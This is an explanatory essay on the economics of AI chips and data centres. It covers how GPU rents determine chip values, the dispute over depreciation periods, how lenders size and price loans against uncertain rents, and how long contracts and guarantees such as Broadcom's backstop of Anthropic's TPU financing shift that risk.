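A chip is worth the rent it will still earn, less the cost of running it, with later money counting for less. In Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, the general version of this calculation is a standard discounted-cash-flow formula. For a chip that has *n* years left, it becomes:

*V* = (*R*₁ − *c*)*h* / (1 + *r*) + (*R*₂ − *c*)*h* / (1 + *r*)² + … + (*R*ₙ − *c*)*h* / (1 + *r*)ⁿ + *S* / (1 + *r*)ⁿ

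*R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the hourly rents in each year, *c* is the running cost per hour, *h* is the number of hours rented in a year, *r* is the yearly return investors require, and *S* is what the owner can sell the chip for at the end.

The two columns describe the same chip and differ only in how fast its rent falls. The chip rents for $3.00 an hour in its first year, lasts six years and has no scrap value. Customers rent it 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year. It costs $0.40 an hour to run, and investors require a 10% return.

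| | Rents fall 10% a year | Rents fall 35% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rent in year 4 | $2.19 | $0.82 |
| Hourly rent in year 6 | $1.77 | $0.35 |
| Cash after running costs, year 1 | $15,900 | $15,900 |
| Cash after running costs, year 4 | $11,000 | $2,600 |
| Value when new | $53,700 | $28,600 |
| Value after three years | $24,200 | $3,000 |

In the fourth year the rent in the first column is 2.7 times the rent in the right-hand column, but at the start of that year the chip is worth eight times as much. Running costs don't fall with the rent, so they take up a growing share of it. In the right-hand column the owner switches the chip off after five years because the rent no longer covers its electricity and space. A buyer who paid $40,000 would come out $13,700 ahead in the first column and $11,400 behind in the right-hand one. The required return matters much less, since raising it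 from 10% to 15% lowers the value of a new chip in the first column by 12%.

Both rates of decline are realistic, and the H100's rent has fallen at close to either rate, depending on the measure. Between the second half of 2023 and March 2026, it fell by about 30% a year on SemiAnalysis's composite index and by about 9% a year on one-year contracts, which started at much lower prices and so had less far to fall. Ornn's estimates of future rents vary almost as widely between chips. Its August 2026 estimates for longer contracts implied that in the fourth and fifth years from then, a B200 would rent for 31% of its August 2026 price, a fall of roughly 25% a year. The equivalent figure for the A100 was 74%, a fall of about 7% a year. Ornn's analysts produce these estimates themselves, and nobody has to trade at those prices.

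Second-hand prices fall faster than rents, as the formula predicts, because a used chip has fewer years of rent left to earn. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running AI models on discarded hardware, found that an A100 cost $1,900 in March 2026, 84% less than at launch. Its price had fallen by about 27% a year, compared with 18% for its rent. The V100, the generation before it, cost $60, 99.4% less than at launch. In the curves fitted to both chips' prices, the rate of loss increases with age.

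High early rents can make up for a steep decline later. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate, with a wide margin of error, that a recent AI data centre earns back its cost in about a year at on-demand prices. Zeoli calculates that, at spot rents, an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, would have netted $32,500 in its first year and $17,800 in its second. At the contract prices of late 2023, it would have brought in about $22,600 in its first year, even if the customer paid for every hour.

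### The dispute over depreciation

Companies spread the purchase price of their chips over the years they expect to use them, rather than revaluing them every time rents change. This yearly charge, called depreciation, reduces reported profit. Most companies use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount each year, so a $40,000 chip costs $6,667 a year over six years or $13,333 a year over three. The number of years chosen therefore affects reported profit, even though the company has already paid for the chip.

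Hyperscalers generally depreciate their chips over five or six years. Neoclouds buy the same chips but differ more widely, with CoreWeave using six years and Nebius four, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, called such long depreciation periods "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that they were unjustified for chips with a product cycle of two to three years, and estimated that companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to The Wealth Advisor's *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Accuses AI Hyperscalers Of Artificially Boosting Earnings*. Friedman's *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News* gets close to that figure by assuming that chips last three years instead of six, which adds $50–60 billion a year to depreciation.

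Chips can run and earn money for more than three years, even though a better product arrives every two or three years. Google and Microsoft kept several earlier Nvidia chips in their clouds for seven to nine years, and Zeoli cites records from an American research cluster that replaced only 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. Customers also still want older chips. In 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, nine years after the chip's launch (박, 2026, *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*).

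The best-known reply to Burry is Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Sternstein compared Ornn's rental prices with a line that falls evenly to zero over six years. In October 2026, every chip rented for 9% to 143% more than the line implied. Sternstein concedes that rents for the A100 and H100 had been below the line for longer than above it, but argues that the market changed in April 2026 and that the higher rents may last.

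The comparison is an easy test to pass, because the line shows a chip's current rent, while depreciation tracks its value, which depends on future rent. If a chip's rent fell exactly along the line to zero, then after three years it would still earn half its original rent, but only a quarter of its lifetime rent would lie ahead, while the accounts would show half of its cost remaining. A rent 9% above the line doesn't close that gap, though one 143% above it might, if it lasted. *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026) raises the same objection with Bitcoin-mining machines, whose remaining earnings drop much faster than their straight-line book value.

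A chip that was very profitable early on can still pass. After three years, Zeoli's H100 would have a book value of $20,000 and about $36,000 of cash still to come, assuming rents hold at $2.35. He thinks depreciating chips over six years is about right, but that companies should charge more of the cost in the early years, when most of the money arrives. By his figures, a method that does this would charge $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the sixth. While a company's fleet is growing by 50% a year, straight-line depreciation equals 31% of its cash after running costs. If growth stopped, the share would rise to 40%, and profits would shrink even if rents and policy stayed the same.

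A year of high rents also can't show what chips bought in 2026 will earn in 2030. Kshirsagar applied the same rental test in December 2025, when H100s rented for $2.10 and A100s for $1.35 on Silicon Data's index, and concluded that the market for older chips was too weak to support five- or six-year lives. Kshirsagar also thought that those rents barely covered running costs, which is hard to reconcile with Zeoli's figure of $0.40. Ten months later, Sternstein applied the test and reached the opposite conclusion about chip lives. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that shortages and gluts can make any single reading of the market misleading, and that a working chip doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment was good.

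The A100 may also be a poor guide because few older chips exist compared with the number the industry is installing now. With the fleet growing by 50% a year, about 61% of chips are no more than two years old, and these will age together. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU Depreciation* forecasts that chips will move from training to running models in their third and fourth years, and to routine work in their fifth. A100s moved to less demanding work during a shortage. The same shift would be much harder if millions of chips had to move to work that earned less just as a large new generation arrived.

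If rents collapse, a company's accounts will reflect it late and all at once. Under American rules, as Rajgopal explains, a company writes equipment down only when the undiscounted cash it still expects from it falls below the book value. Suppose the chip in the example cost $40,000 and rents fell by 35% a year. After three years its book value would be $20,000 and the cash still to come about $3,400, so the company would have to recognise a loss of around $17,000. Friedman makes a similar point in *The GPU Risk No One is Managing* with a $25,000 chip that might sell after 30 months for $8,000 to $18,000, depending on the cost and quality of the next generation.

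The evidence so far supports the companies' view of how long chips stay useful, but it supports their critics' view of how evenly the chips lose value. Burry's claim that the chips would be obsolete within three years looks wrong for the A100 and H100. Nobody yet knows whether it will hold for Blackwell chips, which make up much of what lenders are now financing.

### Why the value of a cluster depends on who runs it

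The formula assumes that the owner can keep the chips running and find customers for them, but a lender that takes over a cluster after a default may be able to do neither. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan made to xAI in June 2025. If xAI defaults, the lenders may take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it out until they have recovered their money. They would need engineers who know which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, and much of that knowledge is unwritten and is lost when the staff leave.

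McNulty supports this with a widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year, or about 50 GPUs a day at Colossus. Zeoli shows that the figure, which comes from Meta, counts interruptions to a training run, most of which need only a restart. At the H100 replacement rate he cites, Colossus would lose four or five chips a day. This makes the hardware look more durable than the 9% figure suggests, but operators still have to deal with about 50 interruptions a day, and some faulty chips produce wrong results without stopping.

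The same site can also be worth more to one operator than to another. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 even though SpaceX had trouble with it, which Constantin attributes to slow connections and mismatched chips. A lender who looked only at SpaceX's use of the site would have undervalued it, while one who assumed every buyer could run it as well as Anthropic might overvalue it.

Selling the chips separately is a poor alternative. On Zeoli's figures, even an A100 at the bottom of the rental range earns about $3,800 a year after running costs, twice the $1,900 that a used one cost in March. Buyers may have expected rents to fall, but most of the gap probably exists because a chip sold on its own lacks a server, a network, power and a customer. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *The Second Contract* that operators rarely move a rack after installing it, and that loan agreements bar CoreWeave, IREN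 and Nscale from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

The chips' later value therefore depends mostly on the rent in the next contract at the same site. The owner will accept any rent that is better than leaving a powered rack idle, and the customer will pay no more than it would cost to supply its own computing. Between those limits, the rent depends on how much each side needs the other. Microsoft, which can build its own data centres, accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026, CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for only 40%, which should strengthen CoreWeave's position when contracts come up for renewal.

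## How uncertain rent makes loans smaller and more expensive

A lender has to decide how much to lend on a cluster years before anyone knows the rent in its second contract. The lender can't earn more than its interest even if rents are high, so it concentrates on avoiding default, as Bracewell's *Merchant Risk and the Energy Transition* explains for power plants. It bases the loan on a low rent that it is fairly sure the chips will earn. The less it knows about future rents, the lower that figure has to be.

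### How lenders decide the size of a loan

Lenders' main test is the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash a project generates in a period divided by the interest and principal due in that period. At a ratio of 1.3, the project generates $1.30 for every dollar due. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that banks look for a ratio of at least 1.3 when they lend to clusters for which Nvidia guarantees a minimum rent. The resulting loan is usually 70% to 80% of the equipment's value.

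To size the loan, the lender takes a pessimistic rent, subtracts running costs, divides by the required ratio and discounts the result:

loan = ((*R* − *c*) × *h* / *k*) × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

*R* is the pessimistic hourly rent, *c* is the running cost per hour, *h* is the number of hours billed in a year, *k* is the coverage ratio, *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the number of yearly payments. The part after the multiplication sign converts the yearly payment into the size of the loan that *n* such payments can repay.

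Suppose a GPU system costs $70,000, customers pay for 8,000 hours a year (91% of the time), running costs are $0.80 an hour, and the lender offers a five-year loan at 6%. At a pessimistic rent of $3.00 an hour, the system generates $17,600 a year after running costs. This income must be at least 1.3 times the yearly loan payment, so the payment can be at most about $13,500, which repays a loan of about $57,000. At a rent of $2.00, the system generates only $9,600 a year and supports a loan of about $31,000. Cutting the rent by a third cuts the loan by 45%, because running costs stay the same.

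Each of the lower rows in this table changes one assumption in the $3.00 case.

| Assumption changed | Loan | Share of the $70,000 price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $57,000 | 81% |
| Interest rate of 10% instead of 6% | $51,300 | 73% |
| Loan of three years instead of five | $36,200 | 52% |
| Rent of $2.00 instead of $3.00 | $31,100 | 44% |
| Coverage ratio of 2.4 instead of 1.3 | $30,900 | 44% |

The interest rate has the smallest effect. A lender who doubts the rent can assume a lower one or demand a higher ratio, which has almost the same effect in this example. The lender can also require full repayment by the end of the customer's first contract, so that repayment doesn't depend on later rent.

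The ratio still matters after the lender pays out the loan. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 requires a ratio of at least 1.35, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). USDai, which lends against GPUs, checks every quarter that its borrowers' ratios are at least 1.15. In electricity projects, a minor breach of such a minimum means that spare cash goes to paying down the debt instead of to the owners, and a serious breach lets the lenders take over the project company, according to Gohdes's *On spot revenues, capital structure and trade off theory* (2025). In the $3.00 example, the system can meet its payments until the rent falls to $2.49, but with a minimum ratio of 1.15 the owners would stop receiving money at $2.75.

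The pessimistic rent is easy to choose for the years in which a reliable customer has promised to pay a fixed price. For later years, the rating agency KBRA (2026) argues that the central question is whether customers would still pay an attractive price for chips that still work. The same problem can arise sooner with a financially weak customer, which may stop paying during the first contract. In *Financing the Data Center Boom*, Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues (2026) advise investors with such a customer to get a guarantee from a stronger company or to work out what the site would earn from another tenant.

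Rents also tend to fall as chips age, so a lender may assume a lower rent for each year. Suppose it assumes $3.00 in the first year and a 20% fall each year after. By the fifth year the rent is $1.23 and the system generates only $3,400 in cash. If the yearly payments are equal, they must be small enough to afford in that last year, which limits the loan to $11,000. If the payments shrink in line with the cash, the loan can be about $33,000, and the borrower repays 61% of it within two years. 9fin, a news service that covers debt markets, reports that investors liked a CoreWeave loan partly because the company would repay all of it in instalments, which eased their worry about what the chips would be worth later.

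Faster repayment also reduces the lender's loss when chip prices fall. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) gives the example of a $1 billion cluster financed with $700 million of debt. The cluster's resale value falls by 57% in two years, as SemiAnalysis's composite H100 rent did between 2023 and 2025, leaving it worth $430 million. Feeley compares this with the original debt, which gives a shortfall of $270 million. But if the borrower were repaying the loan in five equal yearly payments at 9% interest, it would owe about $456 million after two years, and the shortfall would be about $26 million.

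Some lenders base the loan on what the chips would sell for rather than on the rent. In a stylised example from *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, by the newsletter writer lesbarclays, these lenders advance 50% to 60% of the price in an orderly sale, or nearly 70% if the rental contracts are strong. An H100 that costs $35,000 to $40,000 new might fetch $20,000 to $25,000 in such a sale, so even the largest loan would cover at most half the price of a new chip.

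### How smaller loans limit what a builder can buy

The builder has to pay for whatever the lender won't. If the lender's advance rate, the share of the cost that it will lend, is *a*, each dollar of the builder's own money buys this many dollars of equipment:

1 / (1 − *a*)

At an advance rate of 80%, each dollar of the builder's own money buys $5 of equipment, and at 50% it buys $2. Lowering the advance rate reduces purchases more when the rate is high. A cut from 80% to 70% reduces what the builder can buy by a third, while a cut from 50% to 40% reduces it by a sixth.

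In the $70,000 example, the builder must put in about $13,000 of its own money per system with the larger loan and $39,000 with the smaller one. A neocloud with $1 billion to invest could therefore buy about 77,000 systems if the lender assumed a rent of $3.00, but fewer than 26,000 if it assumed $2.00. The lender might expect an average rent of $4.00 in both cases, so a cluster can shrink by two-thirds just because the lender becomes less sure how far rents could fall.

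This arithmetic matters less to a hyperscaler, which can use cash from its other businesses. A neocloud can try to sell more shares or ask customers to pay early. Nishball and colleagues found a few neoclouds in mid-2026 that would still rent out chips for a year at a time, sometimes demanding the whole contract value up front. Those payments could cover the entire cost of the cluster, so the neocloud would not need to borrow. But customers accept such terms only when chips are scarce, and only customers with plenty of cash can meet them.

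Lack of a loan can also stop a project before construction begins. To win a customer, a neocloud has to show that it can pay deposits on the equipment. The investors who would supply the money want to see a customer and a lender first, and so do landlords with data centre space. Builders often get round this with help from a private equity firm that has arranged similar deals, according to Nishball and colleagues, but the deal can fail if the lender offers less than the others expected.

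### How a higher interest rate raises the break-even rent

To break even, an owner has to charge enough to cover running costs and the yearly charge on the equipment, spread over the hours that customers pay for:

break-even rent = *c* + (*P* / *h*) × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

*P* is the purchase price, and *r* is now the cost of capital. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model* also calculates an hourly cost from the price of servers, electricity, data-centre space and capital. For the $70,000 system, the equipment charge, spread over five years, is $2.08 an hour at a 6% cost of capital and $2.31 at 10%, a rise of 11%. Adding $0.80 an hour for running costs gives break-even rents of $2.88 and $3.11, a difference of 8%.

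Customers could easily pay an extra 23 cents in a year when the rent of a B200 almost quadrupled. But an owner who has already signed a fixed-price contract can't pass the cost on, and one who competes with hyperscalers, which borrow more cheaply, may not be able to either. The increase then reduces the owner's profit.

In SemiAnalysis's model, reported by Nishball and colleagues, raising a neocloud's cost of funding from 5.62% to 10% cuts its pre-tax margin from 14.8% of revenue to 5.4%. A leading neocloud pays roughly 10% on bonds with no chips or customer contracts pledged to the lender. At the lower margin, rent 5.4% below plan would wipe out the profit if costs stayed the same. Lenders who charge more because rent might fall therefore make the borrower more vulnerable to that fall.

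The loss of margin looks large next to the 23-cent increase. If a 4.38-point rise in the interest rate takes 9.4% of revenue, the cluster's debt must be about 2.1 times its yearly revenue. That is plausible for a new loan, but the debt shrinks as the borrower repays it, so these margins probably describe an early year better than the cluster's whole life.

### What lenders charge for price risk

Lenders have much more experience of price risk with wind farms. Some farms sell all their power at a fixed price under a long contract, and others take whatever the spot market pays. *Renewable entry costs, project finance and the role of revenue quality* (Gohdes and Simshauser, 2022) reports the terms that 14 active lenders and investors in Australia said they would expect in each case. The table gives their average answers. The contract in the middle column is with an ordinary company that has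 an investment-grade credit rating.

| | Contract for all output | Spot price only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the cost financed with debt | 69% | 41% |
| Spread on the debt | 180 basis points | 260 basis points |
| Return that owners want | 8% | 12.25% |

The spread rises by less than one percentage point, but each dollar of the owners' money buys $1.69 of wind farm instead of $3.25. As in the GPU example, uncertainty about prices shrinks the loan more than it raises the interest rate. The respondents also cared who the buyer was. A contract with a state government for half the output led to about the same cost of power as a contract with a company for all of it.

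Gohdes put similar terms into a model of a South Australian wind farm, with a coverage ratio of 1.35 for contract income and 2.40 for spot income. The break-even price of power was A$81.7 per megawatt-hour with a full contract and 37% higher, at A$111.8, without one. Contracts for 80% to 95% of the output supported as much debt as a full contract, with little added risk of default. With less than half the output under contract, quarterly income varied too much for a normal project loan. If the same holds for chips, a neocloud could rent out some of its capacity at spot prices and still borrow almost as much.

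That model takes the spreads and ratios as inputs, so it measures the cost of lenders' caution but doesn't show whether the caution is justified. Chips differ from wind farms in ways that should make lenders more careful. A turbine lasts decades, and newer turbines don't usually make it uncompetitive within a few years. Lenders to Australian wind farms can also study many years of half-hourly power prices, while the record of H100 rents goes back only to 2023.

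Two CoreWeave loans suggest roughly how much lenders charge for the same risk with chips. In May 2026 the company borrowed $3.1 billion at 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans in dollars, and its customers' contracts lasted as long as the loan. In August it borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years at 5.5 points above SOFR, but the contracts behind that loan averaged three years. Moody's and Fitch gave both loans the same ratings. Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026) concludes that lenders charged the extra percentage point because they don't know what the chips will rent for after the contracts end. CoreWeave (2026) presented the longer loan as a sign that lenders were confident about demand for GPUs. Both readings can be right, since the lenders accepted the risk but charged more for it.

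The charge was fairly small. If CoreWeave repays the loan in equal yearly amounts at about 9% interest, it will still owe 45% of it after three years, when the average contract ends. An extra percentage point of interest adds up to about 3% of the original loan over five years, which would cover a loss of about 7% of that remaining debt. Evidently the lenders either didn't expect the chips to be worthless by then or trusted CoreWeave, which guarantees the debt, to pay anyway.

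The comparison is imperfect because other things changed between May and August. The August loan had a wider range of customers, which should have lowered the spread, but investors may have become warier of AI debt in general. The total cost of both loans also moves with SOFR unless the borrower has fixed the rate with a separate contract. The Federal Reserve had recently raised interest rates when The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* appeared in September 2026, so borrowers were paying more for reasons unrelated to rents.

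The gap is larger in USDai's published rates. USDai charges borrowers 10% to 12% a year if their customer has a weaker credit rating but has signed a contract for several years, and 12% to 15% if they rent out their chips on demand or at spot prices.

### When uncertainty should raise the cost of capital

A higher interest rate doesn't always mean that lenders earn more. A lender that wants to earn an average of 6% on one-year loans has to charge 9.3% if it expects 5% of borrowers to default and repay only 40% of what they owe. The cost of capital, in the economist's sense, rises only if investors want a higher average return after losses from defaults.

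Whether a risk matters to investors depends on what else they own. An investor with stakes in a hundred clusters needn't worry much about a cooling failure at one, or about a customer who moves from one to another, because such losses largely average out. But a fall in all GPU rents would hurt every cluster at once. Feeley points out that a neocloud's revenue, collateral and customers all weaken in the same conditions. Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026) extends this to the companies that share the risk with lenders. Customers who pay early and chip makers who give guarantees also depend on continued demand for AI, so spreading a loan's risk among them protects the lender less than it appears to.

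The reason rents fall also matters to investors who own a broad range of shares and bonds. If demand for AI collapses, shares in Nvidia and the hyperscalers will probably fall too, and investors want extra return for a loan that fails when the rest of their portfolio does badly. If rents fall because better chips or algorithms make AI much cheaper, many companies that use AI will gain, and their shares may offset some of the loss. Lenders should therefore charge more for uncertainty about demand than for uncertainty about technology, although they can't easily separate the two.

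Investors may also become unwilling to take on more of a single kind of risk. Microsoft researchers warn that the market may have reached that point (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026, *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*). They expect the cost of capital to rise unless companies get much more work out of each chip. They show that sorting user requests by length in software can roughly halve the number of GPUs needed to serve them, but they offer little evidence about investors. Their warning is still reasonable if a small group of insurers and credit funds holds much of the debt.

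The economist Robert Merton explained in 1974 why uncertainty makes debt more expensive even when it doesn't change what the borrower's assets are worth. When the debt falls due, the lender receives either what it is owed or the value of the assets, whichever is smaller. It is as if the lender had made a perfectly safe loan and also sold the owners an option to hand over the assets instead of paying:

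value of risky debt = value of safe debt − value of the owners' option

The more the assets' value fluctuates, the more the option is worth. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 and will owe a lender $80 in three years, and that safe loans pay 4%. Under Merton's formula, if the assets' value typically moves by 25% a year, the lender should advance $66.70 for the $80, which is an interest rate of 6.3%. If the assets are still worth $100 but their value typically moves by 50% a year, the lender should advance only $54.90, at a rate of 13.4%.

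However, the owners gain exactly what the lender loses, with their share of the assets worth $33.30 in the calmer case and $45.10 in the more volatile one. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that without taxes, default costs and similar frictions, the mix of debt and equity doesn't affect the overall cost of capital. If investors want a 10% return on a cluster overall, and lenders supply 80% of the money at 7%, the owners need a return of 22% because they carry nearly all the risk. If lenders supply half the money at 7%, the owners need only 13%, and the average is still 10%.

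The wind-farm survey seems to contradict this, because owners with more debt accepted lower returns. Gohdes and Simshauser attribute this to contracts, which make the whole project safer by moving the price risk to the buyer of the power, or to taxpayers if the buyer is a government. In return, the buyer gets cheaper power. A company that promises to pay for GPUs for five years, whether or not it uses them, likewise takes on the price risk in return for cheaper computing.

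Price risk can still raise the overall cost of capital through default losses and taxes, which the theory leaves out. Default destroys value, especially if the engineers who know a cluster leave, as McNulty fears would happen at Colossus. If a cluster has a 20% chance of default and default destroys 30% of its value, investors lose 6% of the value on average, however they divide the loss. A smaller loan also increases the tax bill, because there is less interest to deduct.

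Lenders' inexperience also makes loans more expensive. Nishball and colleagues write that most banks still know little about what a cluster costs to run or how demand for AI affects demand for chips, so they rely on a strong company's promise to pay. SemiAnalysis sells advice to such lenders, which gives it a reason to stress their ignorance, but the point is sound. A lender with three years of data can't tell whether the chance of a $2.00 rent is one in ten or one in a hundred, and a cautious lender will assume the worse of the two.

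This part of the cost should fall as lenders gain experience. Wing puts the interest rate on early GPU loans at about 14% in 2023, well above what CoreWeave paid in 2026. Some lenders to power plants have already accepted uncertain revenue. In projectfinance.law's *Financing in an era of shorter PPAs*, a 2019 panel discussion, the investor Himanshu Saxena described a loan for gas plants with no long-term contracts. Lenders offered three times as much as the borrower wanted, and such loans cost about 350 basis points above the reference rate. Another speaker on the panel, however, said that money was easier to raise for a project with a ten-year contract.

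Like inexperience, insurance rules make borrowing more expensive. Feeley notes that American life insurers must set aside capital equal to about 1% of the value of a bond rated A−, but 9.5% for one rated single-B. If that capital has to earn ten percentage points more than the bond, the insurer needs about 0.85 percentage points of extra yield on the single-B bond. CoreWeave's May and August loans have ratings between the two, so the effect on them should be smaller. Some insurers may refuse weaker debt altogether, which would matter more to a neocloud than the extra yield.

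### The value of waiting and the cost of delay

Builders can respond to uncertainty by waiting until they know more. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treat the chance to invest as an option that a company uses up when it commits its money. Suppose a builder can spend $70,000 on a system whose future earnings are equally likely to be worth $110,000 or $50,000, and it will learn which in a year. If it builds now, it gains $10,000 on average. If it waits, it builds only in the good case, so it has a 50% chance of gaining $40,000. At a 10% discount rate, that chance is worth about $18,200 today, so waiting is better even though building now would be profitable on average. Companies that reason this way want a return well above their cost of capital before they build.

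The example assumes that waiting costs nothing, which is far from true when chips are scarce. If a year's delay reduces the payoff in the good outcome by more than $18,000, the builder should go ahead at once. At a rent of $3.00 an hour, the $70,000 system earns $17,600 a year after running costs, so the choice is close. At $8.92, the rent for a B200 on Ornn's index in early December, the system would earn about $65,000 a year. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated a payback of about one year at on-demand prices, which implies a similar cost of delay.

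*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) applies the same reasoning to data centres that are waiting for electricity. It estimates the loss by multiplying the number of idle GPUs by the hours lost and the spot rent, using $2.40 an hour for an H100. By that formula, a site with 100,000 GPUs loses $2.1 billion if it opens a year late. The formula overstates the loss because it ignores the electricity costs that idle chips avoid. Deducting the $0.80 an hour from the earlier example lowers the figure to $1.4 billion.

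Even that may be too high. A builder who waits can buy next year's chip, which may do more work for the money and will stay useful for longer. Rents may fall once other delayed sites open. But a rival may meanwhile take the power connection or sign up the customer, and the builder then loses the option to build. This rivalry encourages everyone to build early, which makes a later glut more likely and gives lenders another reason to assume low rents.

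A shortage of compute can give a builder a reason to start at once without giving its bank a reason to lend more. The owner keeps most of the high early rents, while the lender gets the same interest and still depends on what the chips earn in the fourth and fifth years. At $8.92 an hour, the $70,000 system could repay the whole $57,000 loan from its first year's cash, but only if the loan agreement required the owner to use the cash that way. With five equal payments, most of that cash would go to the owner.

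## Long contracts and guarantees that protect lenders from falling rents

Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer pays a fixed price for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. If the contract covers the chips' fourth and fifth years, the lender doesn't need to guess what they will earn then. Most large loans to neoclouds depend on such contracts, which usually last five years. Nishball and colleagues found in mid-2026 that lenders had little interest in other arrangements and wanted an investment-grade company either to be the customer or to guarantee the payments.

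### How a contract swaps rent risk for credit risk

In the earlier example of a $70,000 GPU system, a lender that feared rents might fall to $2.00 an hour would lend about $31,000. If Meta had promised to pay $3.00 an hour for five years, the same lender could base the loan on $3.00 and lend about $57,000, even if it was just as worried that market rents would fall.

With a contract, the lender depends on the customer to pay. Suppose there is a 30% chance that rents fall too low to repay the loan, and a 2% chance that the customer defaults. The lender loses money only if both happen, because if the customer defaults while rents are high enough, the lender can rent the chips to someone else. If the two events are unrelated, the chance of a loss is 0.6%. If the customer would default only in a slump that also brought rents down, the chance is 2%. The contract protects the lender much less when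 the customer is weak. With a start-up that would fail in half of all such slumps, the chance of a loss is 15%.

A customer that rents 100,000 chips at $3.00 an hour each pays about $876 million a year more than the market rate if that rate falls to $2.00. A financially strong company will pay anyway, while a weak one may ask for new terms. Either can sublet chips it doesn't need, as some AI start-ups were trying to do in late November, which pushes market rents down further.

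A contract also doesn't help the lender if the neocloud fails to deliver working capacity. CoreWeave's borrowing costs suggest how lenders price these risks. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta, when Meta's own five-year bonds yielded about 5.0% and CoreWeave's unsecured five-year bonds about 10%. Nishball and colleagues interpret the 0.9-point gap between the loan and Meta's bonds as the price of CoreWeave's execution risk, the chance that it builds or runs the cluster badly. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 4.1 points more than the loan, which would add about $350 million a year in interest on $8.5 billion.

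Meta's backing probably accounts for only part of those 4.1 points, because holders of unsecured bonds have no claim on particular chips or contracts. CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan of May 2026 is a fairer comparison. The customers' contracts lasted as long as the loan, but the interest rate was still 4.5 points above SOFR, twice the 2.25-point margin that Nishball and colleagues give for loans backed by a hyperscaler for five years. This suggests that a hyperscaler's backing saves a neocloud roughly two percentage points in interest, although the loans may differ in other ways.

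### The $34.5 billion financing of Anthropic's chips

Anthropic has no public credit rating and only a short record of earning money, so lenders can't rely on its promise to pay as they would on Meta's. In June 2026, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for Anthropic to use. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and profits from their sale, agreed to cover much of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying.

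According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the deal works through a special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform, which borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt, and the racks serve as collateral. The investors, led by funds that Apollo manages, provide the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never have much more money at stake than there is equipment to seize. About $24 billion is due by summer 2027.

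The debt comes in three layers, or tranches.

| Tranche | Size | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Order of repayment after a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 investors first, and Broadcom pays what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. With the full $30 billion of A1 and A2 debt outstanding, those investors would lose principal only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom failed to pay.

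As Epoch AI points out, the 2.75-point gap between A2 and B is only an upper bound on what Broadcom's backstop is worth to investors. On $24 billion, the gap comes to $660 million a year. It also reflects A2's priority over B in repayment, which would make A2 safer even without the backstop. Suppose Anthropic defaulted on the whole $34.5 billion and the racks sold for $31 billion. Without any help from Broadcom, the A1 and A2 investors would recover their $30 billion, and the B investors would get $1 billion of their $4.5 billion.

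That upper bound applies to the interest rate, but the backstop may have had more effect on the size of the loan. Investors bought $4.5 billion of debt without Broadcom's protection, but nobody knows whether they would have bought another $30 billion at a rate Anthropic could afford. The deal is therefore good evidence that investors trust Broadcom, which backed 87% of the debt, but weaker evidence that they trust Anthropic. Epoch AI's view that financing isn't the immediate obstacle depends on suppliers continuing to provide this kind of support.

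### Guaranteed leases on buildings

Anthropic also needed data centres for the chips, and Fluidstack, a cloud company, is leasing five. The companies that own the sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or $10.6 million per megawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a building costs $11 million per megawatt, so lenders seem to be paying for most of the construction. Google supports the leases because it benefits when customers use its chips.

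At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf is using $3.2 billion of debt to construct the buildings. Fluidstack has a ten-year lease, which it can extend twice by five years, and starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

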